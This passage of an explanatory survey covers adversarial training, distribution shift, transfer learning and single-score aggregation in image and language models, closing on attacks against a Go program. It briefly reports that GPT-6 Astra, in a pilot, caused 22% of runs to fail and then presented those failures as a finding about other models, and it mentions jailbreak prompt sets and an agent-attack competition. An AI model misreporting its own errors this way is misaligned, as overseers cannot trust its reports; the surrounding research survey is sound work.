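| ObjectNet | accuracy on household objects, relative to ImageNet accuracy | lower | lower |

The results for backgrounds are convincing because the researchers changed only the background. In the clearest case, a ResNet-50 trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy when ImageNet-9's backgrounds no longer matched the class, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50. The effect was stronger for $\ell_2$ training than for $\ell_\infty$, as the theory predicts.

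ObjectNet is weaker evidence because its photographs also differ from ImageNet's in viewpoint and rotation, so backgrounds may not explain the whole drop. The comparison also relies on the ratio of OOD to ID accuracy, which tends to be higher for more accurate models. A fairer test would compare the adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones of equally low ImageNet accuracy. On ImageNet-C, whose corruptions affect object and background alike, the ratio was about the same for all the models.

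A spurious feature can raise adversarial robustness. Moayeri and colleagues tinted the images in half of CIFAR-10's classes slightly red and those in the other half slightly green, with some exceptions. The more reliably the tint indicated the group of classes, the more accurate the trained networks were under attack, as long as the test images followed the same pattern. Accuracy rose up to four times as much under attack as on unattacked images. A high adversarial score on data from the training source is therefore not evidence that a model relies on core features.

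Adversarial training also improves accuracy under some distribution shifts. Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, tested two ResNet-50s on Stylized ImageNet, which replaces the textures in ImageNet photographs with those of paintings. The adversarially trained network classified 20.1% of the images correctly, compared with 11.4% for the ordinary one. It also did better on photographs that the researchers had blurred or reduced in resolution. Both results fit the idea that adversarial training makes a network rely less on fine texture and more on shape.

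These findings are consistent with the ones about backgrounds. A network that relies less on texture and more on backgrounds should do better when textures change and worse when backgrounds do. In an average over many shifts, these effects could nearly cancel, leaving a small gain like the statistically insignificant one in OOD robustness that Hesse and colleagues measured for adversarial training.

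### Adversarial training and transfer

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, found that adversarially trained networks often transfer better than standard ones, even though adversarial training lowers ImageNet accuracy and higher ImageNet accuracy usually goes with better transfer. They trained four ResNet-based networks on ImageNet with $\ell_2$ budgets from 0 to 5, then adapted each one to 12 other image datasets. The table gives their results for ResNet-50 with frozen features.

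| Dataset | Budget 0 (ordinary) | Budget 0.5 | Budget 1 | Budget 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet itself | 75.8% | 73.2% | 70.4% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.6% | 91.1% | 92.9% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.9% | 74.2% | 77.1% | 79.4% |
| Aircraft models | 37.3% | 41.6% | 41.8% | 39.3% |
| Dishes of food | 65.5% | 64.2% | 62.9% | 58.9% |
| Breeds of cat and dog | 90.9% | 89.6% | 87.8% | 82.5% |

On CIFAR-100, the network with a budget of 3 scored more than 21 points higher than the ordinary one, despite being 13 points less accurate on ImageNet. On food and pets, every budget in the table lowered accuracy. The differences shrank when Salman and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network. Their best robust model then scored 89.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 86.2% for their best ordinary one, and the two were about equal on cars, flowers and pets.

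Image resolution probably explains the difference between datasets. A network that has learned to ignore changes of size $\varepsilon$ can't use smaller details to distinguish two classes. CIFAR images are 32 pixels wide, and enlarging them to ImageNet's 224 pixels turns each pixel into a block of 49, which makes the $\ell_2$ distance between any two images seven times larger. This makes the differences between classes too large for the network to ignore.

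Salman and colleagues tested this by shrinking the images in every dataset to 32 pixels and enlarging them again. The other datasets then behaved much like CIFAR. A budget of 3 raised accuracy on the shrunken pet photographs from 54.0% to 69.4%, although it had lowered accuracy at full resolution. This is good evidence that robust features are better suited to coarse images, but it gives little reason to use them for tasks that depend on fine detail.

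The paper's main comparison makes the benefit of robust training look broader than it probably is. With frozen features, the best robust model beats the best ordinary one by two to four points on birds, food and scenes. In all three cases, the best robust model is the widest network, trained with a budget of 0.01. If an attacker spread that budget evenly over an image, each value would change by about 0.007 of one step on the 0–255 scale. Training against such small changes seems unlikely to matter much, and in the other three networks it changed CIFAR-100 accuracy by about two points or less. In the widest network, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 72.9%, so something else probably differed between its ordinary and robust versions. For ResNet-50, the best robust model leads by less than one point on birds, food and scenes. The gains on CIFAR are more trustworthy because they appear in all four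 networks and mostly grow with the budget.

Higher ImageNet accuracy still predicts better transfer among equally robust models. Salman and colleagues trained six more architectures with a budget of 3 and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. ImageNet accuracy accounted for 97% of the variation in CIFAR-10 accuracy, compared with 79% for ordinary versions of the same architectures. The strong correlation Kornblith and colleagues found between ImageNet accuracy and transfer therefore seems to hold within each kind of training but not between them.

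### Few examples, and later checks

Salman and colleagues used full training sets, so their results provide little evidence about learning from a few examples. Utrera and colleagues fine-tuned 14,400 networks on random subsets of different sizes from six datasets and found that adversarially trained networks had the largest advantage when there were few training images. The advantage was greatest on SVHN's house numbers and KMNIST's handwritten Japanese characters, the two datasets least like ImageNet. This is the most direct evidence that adversarial training can improve few-shot transfer. But SVHN, KMNIST and the two CIFAR datasets all contain small images, for which Salman and colleagues also found the largest gains. It is unclear whether the result would hold for a few high-resolution images per class, such as five photographs of each bird species.

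Shafahi and colleagues had earlier found that an adversarially trained ImageNet network did worse than an ordinary one on CIFAR. Utrera and colleagues suggest that the $\ell_\infty$ attack used in that study explains this result, since their own best results came from $\ell_2$ training. That can't be the whole explanation, because Salman and colleagues also trained networks against $\ell_\infty$ attacks and still saw large gains on CIFAR. With frozen features, training with an attack budget of 4/255 raised ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 78.2% to 93.4%.

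Theorists disagree about whether robustness itself improves transfer. In *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) prove in a simplified model that adversarial training on the source data gives better features, which lead to a more accurate predictor after fine-tuning. In *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue that robustness is neither necessary nor sufficient for good transfer. In their counterexample, all real inputs lie on a thin surface within a larger space, and the opponent can push an input off it. A model's behaviour off the surface determines its robustness but does not affect its accuracy on real inputs from either task.

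Xu and colleagues propose that the benefit comes from regularisation, meaning any constraint that keeps a model simple during training. Adversarial training is one such constraint under some conditions. They prove that a stronger constraint lowers an upper bound on the relative transfer loss, which is the loss on the new task minus the loss on the original one.

However, the relative loss can fall while the model gets worse at both tasks. Suppose the right answer is always 1 in the original task and 0.8 in the new one, and the loss is the distance from the right answer. An unconstrained model learns to answer 1, so its losses are 0 and 0.2 and the relative loss is 0.2. A model whose answers can't exceed 0.5 has losses of 0.5 and 0.3, so its relative loss is −0.2. By this measure it transfers better, although it is less accurate on the new task. The theorem therefore can't explain why robust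 networks reach higher accuracy on CIFAR. Xu and colleagues' experiments are more relevant, because robustness and transfer were negatively correlated in some cases.

### Keeping adversarial robustness on a new task

The robustness itself might also carry over from adversarial pre-training to new tasks. Developers could then run adversarial training once and adapt the model afterwards with little extra computation. Kumano gives theoretical support for this in transformers that learn from examples in a prompt. These models' weights stay fixed, so learning a new task can't undo what they learned in adversarial pre-training.

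Fine-tuning can reduce adversarial robustness even as accuracy rises. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) tracked 231 image models during fine-tuning, across seven methods and six datasets. On Caltech-256, several methods reached about 90% accuracy within 1,000 training steps. Accuracy under a 15-step PGD attack rose to about 25% by step 400, then fell to about 10%. Stopping early would have kept more robustness but given up some accuracy. The attacks used a perturbation limit of 1/255, a quarter of the usual limit for ImageNet, so robustness to a standard attack would be even lower.

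The same study fine-tuned models on one visual style, such as sketches, and tested them on others. Li and colleagues saw no trade-off here, as out-of-distribution accuracy closely followed in-distribution accuracy throughout. A single fine-tuning run can therefore improve a model's accuracy under distribution shift while making the model easier to attack.

They suggest that fine-tuning more of a network lets it use features that are individually weaker and so easier to attack. Their supporting calculation is flawed because it treats increasing a feature's weight as adding a new, independent feature. In their example, full fine-tuning only doubles every weight, which leaves the predictions unchanged. The experiments don't depend on this calculation, but the cause of the decline remains uncertain.

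Developers can also use adversarial training during fine-tuning, but this works poorly if the pre-trained model isn't robust. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) tested this with two such networks on five datasets, using perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 9/255. Accuracy on unaltered images was often far lower than with ordinary fine-tuning, and in some cases the model failed to learn the task. To address this, the paper proposes varying the perturbation budget on a schedule during fine-tuning.

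### Sample efficiency and distribution shift

It seems plausible that models which learn from fewer examples would also do better under distribution shift, because they have less opportunity to learn the peculiarities of their training source. For example, if the word "cat" happens to go with one label in a dataset, a model fine-tuned only on examples without that word can't learn the association.

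Liu, Kumar and colleagues tested this with language models in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (2022). They called one model more sample-efficient than another if it needed fewer training examples to reach the same ID accuracy, and more robust if it had higher OOD accuracy at the same ID accuracy. Two models rarely have the same ID accuracy, so they trained each model on subsets of the training data of different sizes and interpolated between the results.

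They used 14 datasets covering three tasks: inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another), sentiment (judging whether a review is positive or negative), and question answering (finding the answer to a question in a passage). They also tried three ways of improving sample efficiency, including prompt-based fine-tuning, which phrases the task as natural text for the model to complete instead of adding a new output layer.

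| Change | Effect on sample efficiency | Effect on average effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based fine-tuning | better with few examples | better with few examples |
| Larger pre-trained model | better on all three tasks | better only for sentiment |
| More pre-training text (10 million to 1 billion tokens) | better on all three tasks | better for inference and sentiment |

Liu and colleagues found that the benefits of prompt-based fine-tuning faded as the training set grew, and disappeared at about 1,000 examples for inference and 130 for sentiment. They did not try it on question answering, their third task.

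Larger models always needed fewer examples, but this didn't reliably make them more robust, and in one case they were less robust. Liu and colleagues trained models on SST-2, a sentiment dataset of single sentences, and tested them on IMDb, which has reviews of a paragraph or more. Larger models were more accurate on SST-2 but no more accurate on IMDb, so their effective robustness was lower. Liu and colleagues attribute this to input length, because the models had learned the task only from short texts and greater size didn't help them apply it to long ones. Using fewer examples can't fix this, because every SST-2 example is short.

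More pre-training text left average robustness in question answering unchanged but improved it on BioASQ, a set of questions about medical articles. The largest model in the size comparison had 24 layers and is small by current standards, so these results are better evidence that the two properties can change independently than of how 2026 models behave.

In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested more than 350 models on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and on 15 other question-answering datasets. Models that used SQuAD examples only in a prompt, or none at all, scored much higher on the other datasets than the trend among fully fine-tuned models would predict from their SQuAD scores. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT models on more SQuAD examples, from 16 up to 1,024, SQuAD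 scores rose but the average margin over that trend, called effective robustness, fell.

Fine-tuning can still be a reasonable choice. The best fully fine-tuned model scored more than ten points higher on SQuAD than the best model that learned from a prompt, and about the same on average on the other datasets. Its effective robustness was lower only because a model with its higher SQuAD score would be expected to score higher on the other datasets too.

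The two studies seem to disagree about models that see no examples. Awadalla and colleagues found them more robust than fully fine-tuned models, while Liu and colleagues found them no better than models with prompt-based fine-tuning. The different baselines explain part of the disagreement, because full fine-tuning keeps less of what the model could do beforehand. The tasks also differed. Even within question answering, the advantage of using a prompt disappeared on the SearchQA dataset for all but the largest models.

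Awadalla and colleagues also tested two fine-tuning methods for text, FreeLB and RXF, that borrow from adversarial training and aim to make models more robust. Neither noticeably improved effective robustness on the 15 other datasets.

### Broad pre-training and CLIP

CLIP can classify images without fine-tuning. A user writes a short caption for each class, such as "a photo of a badger", and CLIP chooses the caption that best matches the image. CLIP has much higher effective robustness on several natural shifts when used this way on ImageNet's classes than models trained on ImageNet do.

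CLIP differs from those models in its captions, its training objective, and the number and variety of its training images. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (2022), Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested these differences separately as possible causes of CLIP's robustness. They concluded that the variety of the training images was the main cause and that the other differences contributed little or nothing. This fits the suspicion that vision-language models do well on sketches partly because their training data included sketches.

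Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet raises its accuracy there but reduces its effective robustness, and can lower its accuracy under shift. An example with invented numbers shows how. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$. In the fine-tuning data, a core feature and a spurious feature both have mean $2y$ and independent noise of variance 1. After pre-training on varied data, the model uses only the core feature. Fine-tuning then gives the spurious feature the same weight, because it is just as informative in the fine-tuning data. In data from a new source, the spurious feature's mean is $-y$.

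Weight averaging is a simple way to recover some of the loss. It combines the weights before fine-tuning, $\theta_0$, with those after it, $\theta_1$:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1.$$

The table shows the effect with $\alpha=0.5$.

| Model | Weights (core, spurious) | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 1, 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 1, 1 | 99.8% | 76.0% |
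| Average of the two | 1, 0.5 | 99.6% | 91.0% |

Averaging the weights lowers in-distribution accuracy by 0.2 points and recovers 15 points of out-of-distribution accuracy. In-distribution accuracy falls so little because the fine-tuned weights are the best possible for the fine-tuning data, and accuracy changes slowly near a maximum. Under the shift, the fine-tuned weights are far from the best, so the same change in weights makes a large difference to accuracy.

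Real networks aren't linear, but averaging the pre-trained and fine-tuned weights seems to work because the two sets are still close to each other. The average of two unrelated networks is usually useless. *Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-Shot Models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) applied this averaging to CLIP. Accuracy on five shifted versions of ImageNet was 4 to 6 points higher than with earlier methods, and accuracy on ImageNet itself rose by 1.6 points.

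The steady OOD accuracy that Li and colleagues saw during fine-tuning need not contradict this. Their network needed a new output layer for each task, so it couldn't perform the task before fine-tuning and had no accuracy to lose. They also compared OOD accuracy with ID accuracy directly, and a model can lose effective robustness while both are rising.

### Which changes help on several axes

Pre-training on broad data helps on two axes more often than any other change. It usually reduces the number of examples a model needs and often improves accuracy under shift, though there was no average gain in question answering. It does not reliably make a model harder to attack. In comparisons by Hesse and colleagues, larger labelled datasets and vision-language training were both associated with lower adversarial robustness.

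Adversarial training has more mixed side effects. It greatly improves robustness to the attacks it trains against and can help a model learn from small or blurry images. But it usually lowers ordinary accuracy, harms transfer to tasks that depend on fine detail, and can increase reliance on backgrounds. Fine-tuning improves accuracy on the new task but reduces effective robustness. In Li and colleagues' experiments, it also reduced adversarial robustness after the first few hundred steps. Weight averaging reduces the loss under distribution shift, but there is no obvious reason it would protect against an adversary.

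Developers can combine broad data with adversarial training. Wang, Li and colleagues trained a billion-weight network on adversarially attacked images from a captioned web dataset. It is more accurate and more robust than any ImageNet model on the RobustBench leaderboard, so some of the accuracy usually lost in adversarial training is due to too little data or too small a network. Researchers could next test the network on new backgrounds and on new tasks with five examples per class.

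## What a single score hides

Testing a model on several axes gives several scores, but leaderboards usually rank models by one. That score may be an average across axes, an average over examples within one axis, or a general capability score drawn from many benchmarks. Each discards information that can change which model looks best.

### Averaging across axes

Hesse and colleagues combined the nine quality dimensions of their 326 image classifiers into a score called QUBA, short for Quality Understanding Beyond Accuracy. Adding up the raw numbers would make no sense, because accuracy runs from 0 to 1 while some models have hundreds of millions of weights. Hesse and colleagues therefore express every score as a number of standard deviations from the average model, and take a weighted mean:

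$$\mathrm{QUBA}(f)=\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}\sum_{i=1}^{9}w_i\,\frac{s_i(f)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

$s_i(f)$ is model $f$'s score on dimension $i$, and $w_i$ is that dimension's weight. The mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ come from the 326 models, excluding the top and bottom tenth. The sign is reversed for calibration error and model size, where lower is better. Averaging ranks would have been simpler, but ranks don't reflect the size of the differences between models and change whenever someone adds a model.

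By default, accuracy, calibration error, class balance and model size each have a weight of 1. Reliance on the object and reliance on shape each have a weight of 1/2, and the three kinds of robustness each have a weight of 1/3. The weights add up to 6, so adversarial robustness makes up one eighteenth of the score, a third as much as model size.

The result can look odd to anyone who cares mainly about robustness. The table compares CLIP-L/14, a version of CLIP, with ResNet-50.

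| Dimension | CLIP-L/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Adversarial robustness | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Robustness to corruptions | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| OOD robustness | 1.04 | 0.50 |
| Class balance | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Reliance on the object | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Reliance on shape | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.0110 | 0.0021 |
| Weights, in millions (lower is better) | 427 | 25 |
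| QUBA score | −0.65 | −0.31 |
| QUBA rank | 243 | 214 |

CLIP matches or beats ResNet-50 on the first seven dimensions, often by a wide margin. It still ranks 29 places lower, because it is much larger and its confidence is a poorer guide to its accuracy. If those two dimensions counted for nothing, CLIP would come out ahead. (Its lead in adversarial robustness may not be real, since vision-language models as a group scored close to zero under AutoAttack.)

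In this example with invented numbers, changing the score's weights reverses the ranking of two models. The figures in brackets are standard deviations from the mean.

| | OOD accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Few-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the reference models | 60% | 20% | 70% |
| Standard deviation | 10 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| Model P | 75% (+1.5) | 10% (−1) | 75% (+1) |
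| Model Q | 55% (−0.5) | 50% (+3) | 67.5% (−0.5) |

With equal weights, P scores (1.5 − 1 + 1)/3 = 0.50 and Q scores (−0.5 + 3 − 0.5)/3 = 0.67, so Q wins. If OOD accuracy counts double, P scores (3 − 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75 and Q scores (−1 + 3 − 0.5)/4 = 0.38, so P wins. Q's strong adversarial robustness makes up for its below-average results on the other two axes, but whether that is enough to beat P depends on the weights.

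The scaling matters as much as the weights. Suppose more of the reference models were adversarially trained, raising the standard deviation of accuracy under attack to 20 points. Q's lead on that axis would shrink from 4 standard deviations to 2. P's combined lead on the other two axes would still be 3.5 standard deviations, so P would win even with equal weights, although neither model had changed.

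A different attack would similarly change QUBA scores. Under the FGSM and PGD attacks that Hesse and colleagues used, their adversarially trained models averaged 2.9 standard deviations above the mean for adversarial robustness, which adds about 0.16 to a QUBA score. Under AutoAttack, those models would be about 21 standard deviations above the mean, and this dimension alone would add about 1.2 to their scores, more than the highest total QUBA score of any model (1.08).

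That score belongs to EVA02-B/14, whose adversarial robustness of 0.21 is close to the average. Its lead comes from accuracy, robustness to corruptions and new sources, and focus on the object.

Hesse and colleagues checked how stable the ranking is. Five times, they recalculated the means and standard deviations from 100 randomly chosen models and ranked all 326 again. The rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.97. Doubling the weight on accuracy, robustness, calibration or the two dimensions related to shortcuts also had little effect on the top five, but doubling the weight on class balance brought a different family of models to the top.

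These checks do not vary the attack. Doubling all three robustness weights also raises adversarial robustness from only 5.6% to 9.5% of the total weight, so it is a mild test for anyone who expects attackers.

### Averaging within an axis

A score on a single axis is already an average over many examples, and that average can hide a reversal too. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for one in datasets that show accuracy on the line, where models with higher ID accuracy also have higher OOD accuracy. Their method, OODSelect, searches the OOD test set for a subset on which better models do worse:

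1. Train many models on the ID data. Record each model's ID accuracy, and whether it labels each OOD image correctly.
2. Fix the size $S$ of the subset, and give every OOD image $j$ a number $q_j$ between 0 and 1 for how fully it belongs.
3. Adjust these numbers by gradient descent to minimise

$$\mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}},\,\mathrm{acc}_{q}\big)+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_j q_j\Big)^2,$$

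where $\mathrm{acc}_q$ is accuracy on the chosen images and the second term keeps the subset close to the intended size.

4. Measure the correlation again on models that played no part in the search.

Salaudeen and colleagues trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to decide whether an image showed any abnormal finding, then tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth collection. Over all these images, the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 of them (77%), it was −0.60.

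Both figures can be true because a large gain on a minority of the images can outweigh a small loss on the rest. If a better model lowered accuracy on the 55,000 images from 62% to 60% but raised it on the other 16,433 from 60% to 90%, overall accuracy would rise from 61.5% to 66.9%. The correlation of −0.60 also doesn't measure how much accuracy better models lose on the subset, which could be two points or twenty.

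The 77% is also easy to misread. Let $z_j$ be 1 when a model labels image $j$ correctly and 0 otherwise. If we ignore the probit rescaling that Salaudeen and colleagues apply to the accuracies, the covariance between ID accuracy and accuracy on a subset is the average of the covariances for its images:

$$\mathrm{Cov}\Big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}},\,\frac1S\sum_{j}z_j\Big)=\frac1S\sum_{j}\mathrm{Cov}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}},z_j).$$

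If four images have covariances of −3, −1, 1 and 8, the total is 5, so better models do better overall. Without the last image, the total is −3, so the relation is reversed on three quarters of the images taken together, even though better models do better on one of those three. Similarly, the 55,000 X-rays probably include many on which better models do slightly better. The result shows that the positive correlation depends on a minority of the images, which is a weaker claim than saying that better models fail on 77% of them.

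A search through 71,433 images could find almost any pattern, so the best check is to test the subset on held-out models. A subset that exploited the chance errors of some models should not work on others. The reversal also appeared, though more weakly, when the search and the test used different families of architecture. But these tests use new models on the same images, so they can't show whether the next batch of X-rays from the same hospital would contain a similar share of such cases.

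Two further controls are less informative. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, which rules out subset size as the cause, but a random subset should resemble the full set. Subsets of the most frequently misclassified images had correlations near zero, so OODSelect isn't just collecting hard images. However, when nearly every model gets an image wrong, little variation is left for ID accuracy to correlate with.

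The differences between datasets are better evidence that the search can't find a large reversed subset in just any dataset. Salaudeen and colleagues counted a correlation below −0.3 as a reversal. The largest reversed subset was about half of a collection of online comments and a quarter of a set of camera-trap photographs, but only 250 of the 3,929 sketches in PACS.

The cause of the reversal is less certain. Salaudeen and colleagues attribute it to spurious features, and the camera-trap photographs are consistent with that explanation. The correlation was 0.89 over the full set of 6,122 photographs from an unfamiliar location, but −0.77 on a subset of 1,000. Photographs outside the subset tended to resemble the training data, for example by showing a bobcat in the centre of the frame in daylight. The subset included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures.

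Wrong labels could produce the same reversal. If an X-ray's label is wrong, a better model is more likely to give the correct answer and be marked wrong. Vision-language models used without fine-tuning provide some evidence against this explanation. Wrong labels should have penalised the better of these models too, but their accuracy on the selected X-rays still rose with their ID accuracy, with a correlation of 0.94. This is only suggestive, because weak models that differ mainly in how often they answer "finding" could also produce a high correlation. It also doesn't rule out that hospitals use different standards for what counts as a finding.

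Medical records partly describe the subset. About 68% of the selected X-rays had a label for certain conditions of the lining around the lungs, compared with 61% of the full set, which implies only about 38% among the images left out. The proportion with no finding barely differed, at 39% and 38%, so a change in label frequencies can't explain the reversal. Most of the other datasets have no such records, and when Salaudeen and colleagues asked AI models to describe the subsets, the descriptions were unreliable. A hospital can learn from this work that there may be a problem that its average doesn't show, but it would still need to find out which of its patients are affected.

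### A general capability score

A language model's single score usually summarises its results on many benchmarks. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, built such a score to see whether AI safety tests measure anything besides general capability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress.

They collected scores for 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each benchmark to mean 0 and variance 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most across models. A model's value on this sum, called the first principal component, is its capability score. The component accounted for 70.8% of the variance among chat models and 78.3% among 27 base models, which have had no training as assistants.

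That 70.8% is mostly another way of stating how strongly the benchmarks correlate. If every pair of $k$ benchmarks has the same correlation $r$, the first component accounts for a share

$$\frac{1+(k-1)\,r}{k}$$

of the variance. The average correlation between Ren and colleagues' capability benchmarks was 0.675, and with $k=12$ the formula gives 70%. It follows that the figure applies only to the kinds of test that went into it. None of the 12 benchmarks measured how well a model holds up against an opponent, so the capability score could explain most of the variance in them and still be a poor guide to adversarial robustness.

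Ren and colleagues checked this by calculating rank correlations between models' capability and their scores on several adversarial tests. For the image tests, they compared 63 adversarially trained models, using ImageNet accuracy as the capability score.

| Adversarial test | Source of the hostile inputs | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | examples that people wrote to fool earlier language models | 0.82 |
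| AdvGLUE | questions altered to fool earlier language models | 0.66 |
| AdvGLUE++ | stronger alterations, aimed at newer models | 0.46 |
| ImageNet-A | unaltered photographs that are hard for image models | 0.98 |
| Three sets of prompts that try to get around a model's refusals | attacks developed on other models | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| PGD on ImageNet | an attack computed for each model | −0.42 |

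The first four tests add little to the capability score. AdvGLUE alters ordinary language questions, but scores on the unaltered questions already had a correlation of 0.62 with capability, and the alterations barely weakened it. ImageNet-A ranks these image models in almost the same order as ordinary accuracy does.

Ren and colleagues describe this as a contrast between static and dynamic attacks, but that fits only the image results, where PGD adapts to each model. The three sets of prompts were transferred from other models, so for the language models under test they were just as static as AdvGLUE. A likelier reason for the difference is that answering an altered question correctly takes skill, whereas refusing a harmful request depends more on how the developer trained the model to behave. Adaptive attacks on the same chat models could give different correlations.

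With 26 models, the prompts' correlation of −0.3 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.6 to 0.1, so it is weak evidence that more capable models are easier to attack. The PGD result is firmer, with an interval of about −0.6 to −0.2, but it describes a specialised population of image models. More recently, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reported on a public competition to attack 22 language models acting as agents. It found little consistent link between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, which is consistent with a near-zero correlation.

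The formula for a metric can also determine whether it tracks capability. The Brier score is a common measure of how good a model's stated confidence is, and lower is better. Ren and colleagues split it into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[(p_c-c)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[p_c(1-p_c)\big]}_{\text{refinement}},$$

where $c$ is the model's confidence and $p_c$ is how often it is right at that confidence. A model that is right 90% of the time and always 90% confident has perfect calibration and a score of 0 + 0.09 = 0.09. A model that is right 95% of the time but always 100% confident scores 0.0025 + 0.0475 = 0.05. The Brier score prefers the overconfident model because it is more accurate. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy (with signs set so that higher is better), while a measure based on the calibration part alone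 had a correlation of 0.20.

A capability score works best when models differ greatly. Ren and colleagues' sample ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion weights, which scored −7.56, to Mixtral 8x22B, which scored 4.85. Almost any useful test would rank those two in the same order. The variation the first component leaves out matters much more among leading models with nearly equal scores.

### A tie at the top

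Two of the strongest models of late 2026 show how much models with the same overall score can still differ. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra matches Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Epoch also gave both models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Neither met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

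The work tasks differ from benchmarks in ways that could separate two tied models, though they don't belong to any one of the three axes. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain that the work tasks require models to gather context, use tools and exercise judgement, whereas benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade. The earlier models they tested did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended tasks. Mowshowitz similarly describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at hard problems and poor at working out what the user wants.

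An index can also combine opposite strengths. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that, in the previous generation, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Its overall lead came partly from a record 170 in mathematics. On Epoch's work tasks, the two models tied at 65%.

The hand-graded score is also an average. It is the share of items on a marking scheme that the model's work satisfies, so meeting easy items can make up for missing essential ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Hong and colleagues say that every one of the tasks would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. They also removed a chart-making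 task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, so the average covers only work that is still difficult for the models.

The same two models rank in a different order on a different set of tasks. GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology and law. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first, although it calls the model bad at software engineering. The 17-point gap is therefore good evidence that Fable 5.2 is better at tasks like Epoch's, but much weaker evidence that it is better in general.

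### When one number is enough

One good reason single scores remain popular is that running a standard benchmark takes less effort than the alternatives. Few people choosing a model can grade by hand, and few can train up to 4,200 models to examine a single dataset, as Salaudeen and colleagues did.

Averages are also less noisy than their parts. Suppose $k$ standardised scores all depend equally on one shared quality, and every pair has a correlation of $r$. Their plain average then has a correlation of

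$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}}$$

with that quality. For 12 benchmarks with $r=0.675$, this is 0.98, so the average measures what they share almost perfectly. For three scores with $r=0.1$, it is only 0.5.

Another argument for aggregation is that it's often unclear from a list of scores which model to use. If three scores are unrelated, one model beats the other on all three in only a quarter of pairs of models. With nine unrelated scores, that happens in one pair in 256. Choosing between the other pairs means trading one score against another, and a formula with published weights at least makes the trade visible. The choice of weights matters less when scores are correlated, because one model more often leads on all of them and so wins under any positive weights. If three scores follow a Gaussian distribution with pairwise correlations of 0.73, the figure that Djolonga and colleagues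 found between accuracy under shift and transfer, one model leads on all three in about 64% of pairs.

A single score is therefore a reasonable way to narrow a long list of models that differ mainly in overall quality, but a poor way to choose between the last few or to compare models trained differently. It suits adversarial robustness least, because an attacker can keep targeting a model's weak point, and a high score elsewhere doesn't compensate for that.

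For a system that faces attackers, it is safer to set a minimum score under attack and rank only the models that reach it. In the earlier example, a company filtering spam might require 40% accuracy under attack, and only model Q would qualify, however the scores are weighted. An ecologist sorting camera-trap photographs faces no attackers and could ignore the score under attack. Model P is better on the other two scores.

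## Systems that are strong on one axis and weak on another

Weakness on one axis does little harm until a system encounters the conditions it handles badly. Vision-language models, for example, perform well on sketches but poorly under adversarial attack. This hardly matters to someone sorting family photographs, but it matters much more when other people deliberately search for the weakness, as researchers did with programs that play Go.

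### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, trying to enclose territory and capturing groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest Go program with public code, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses the network to look ahead. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program considers before each move.

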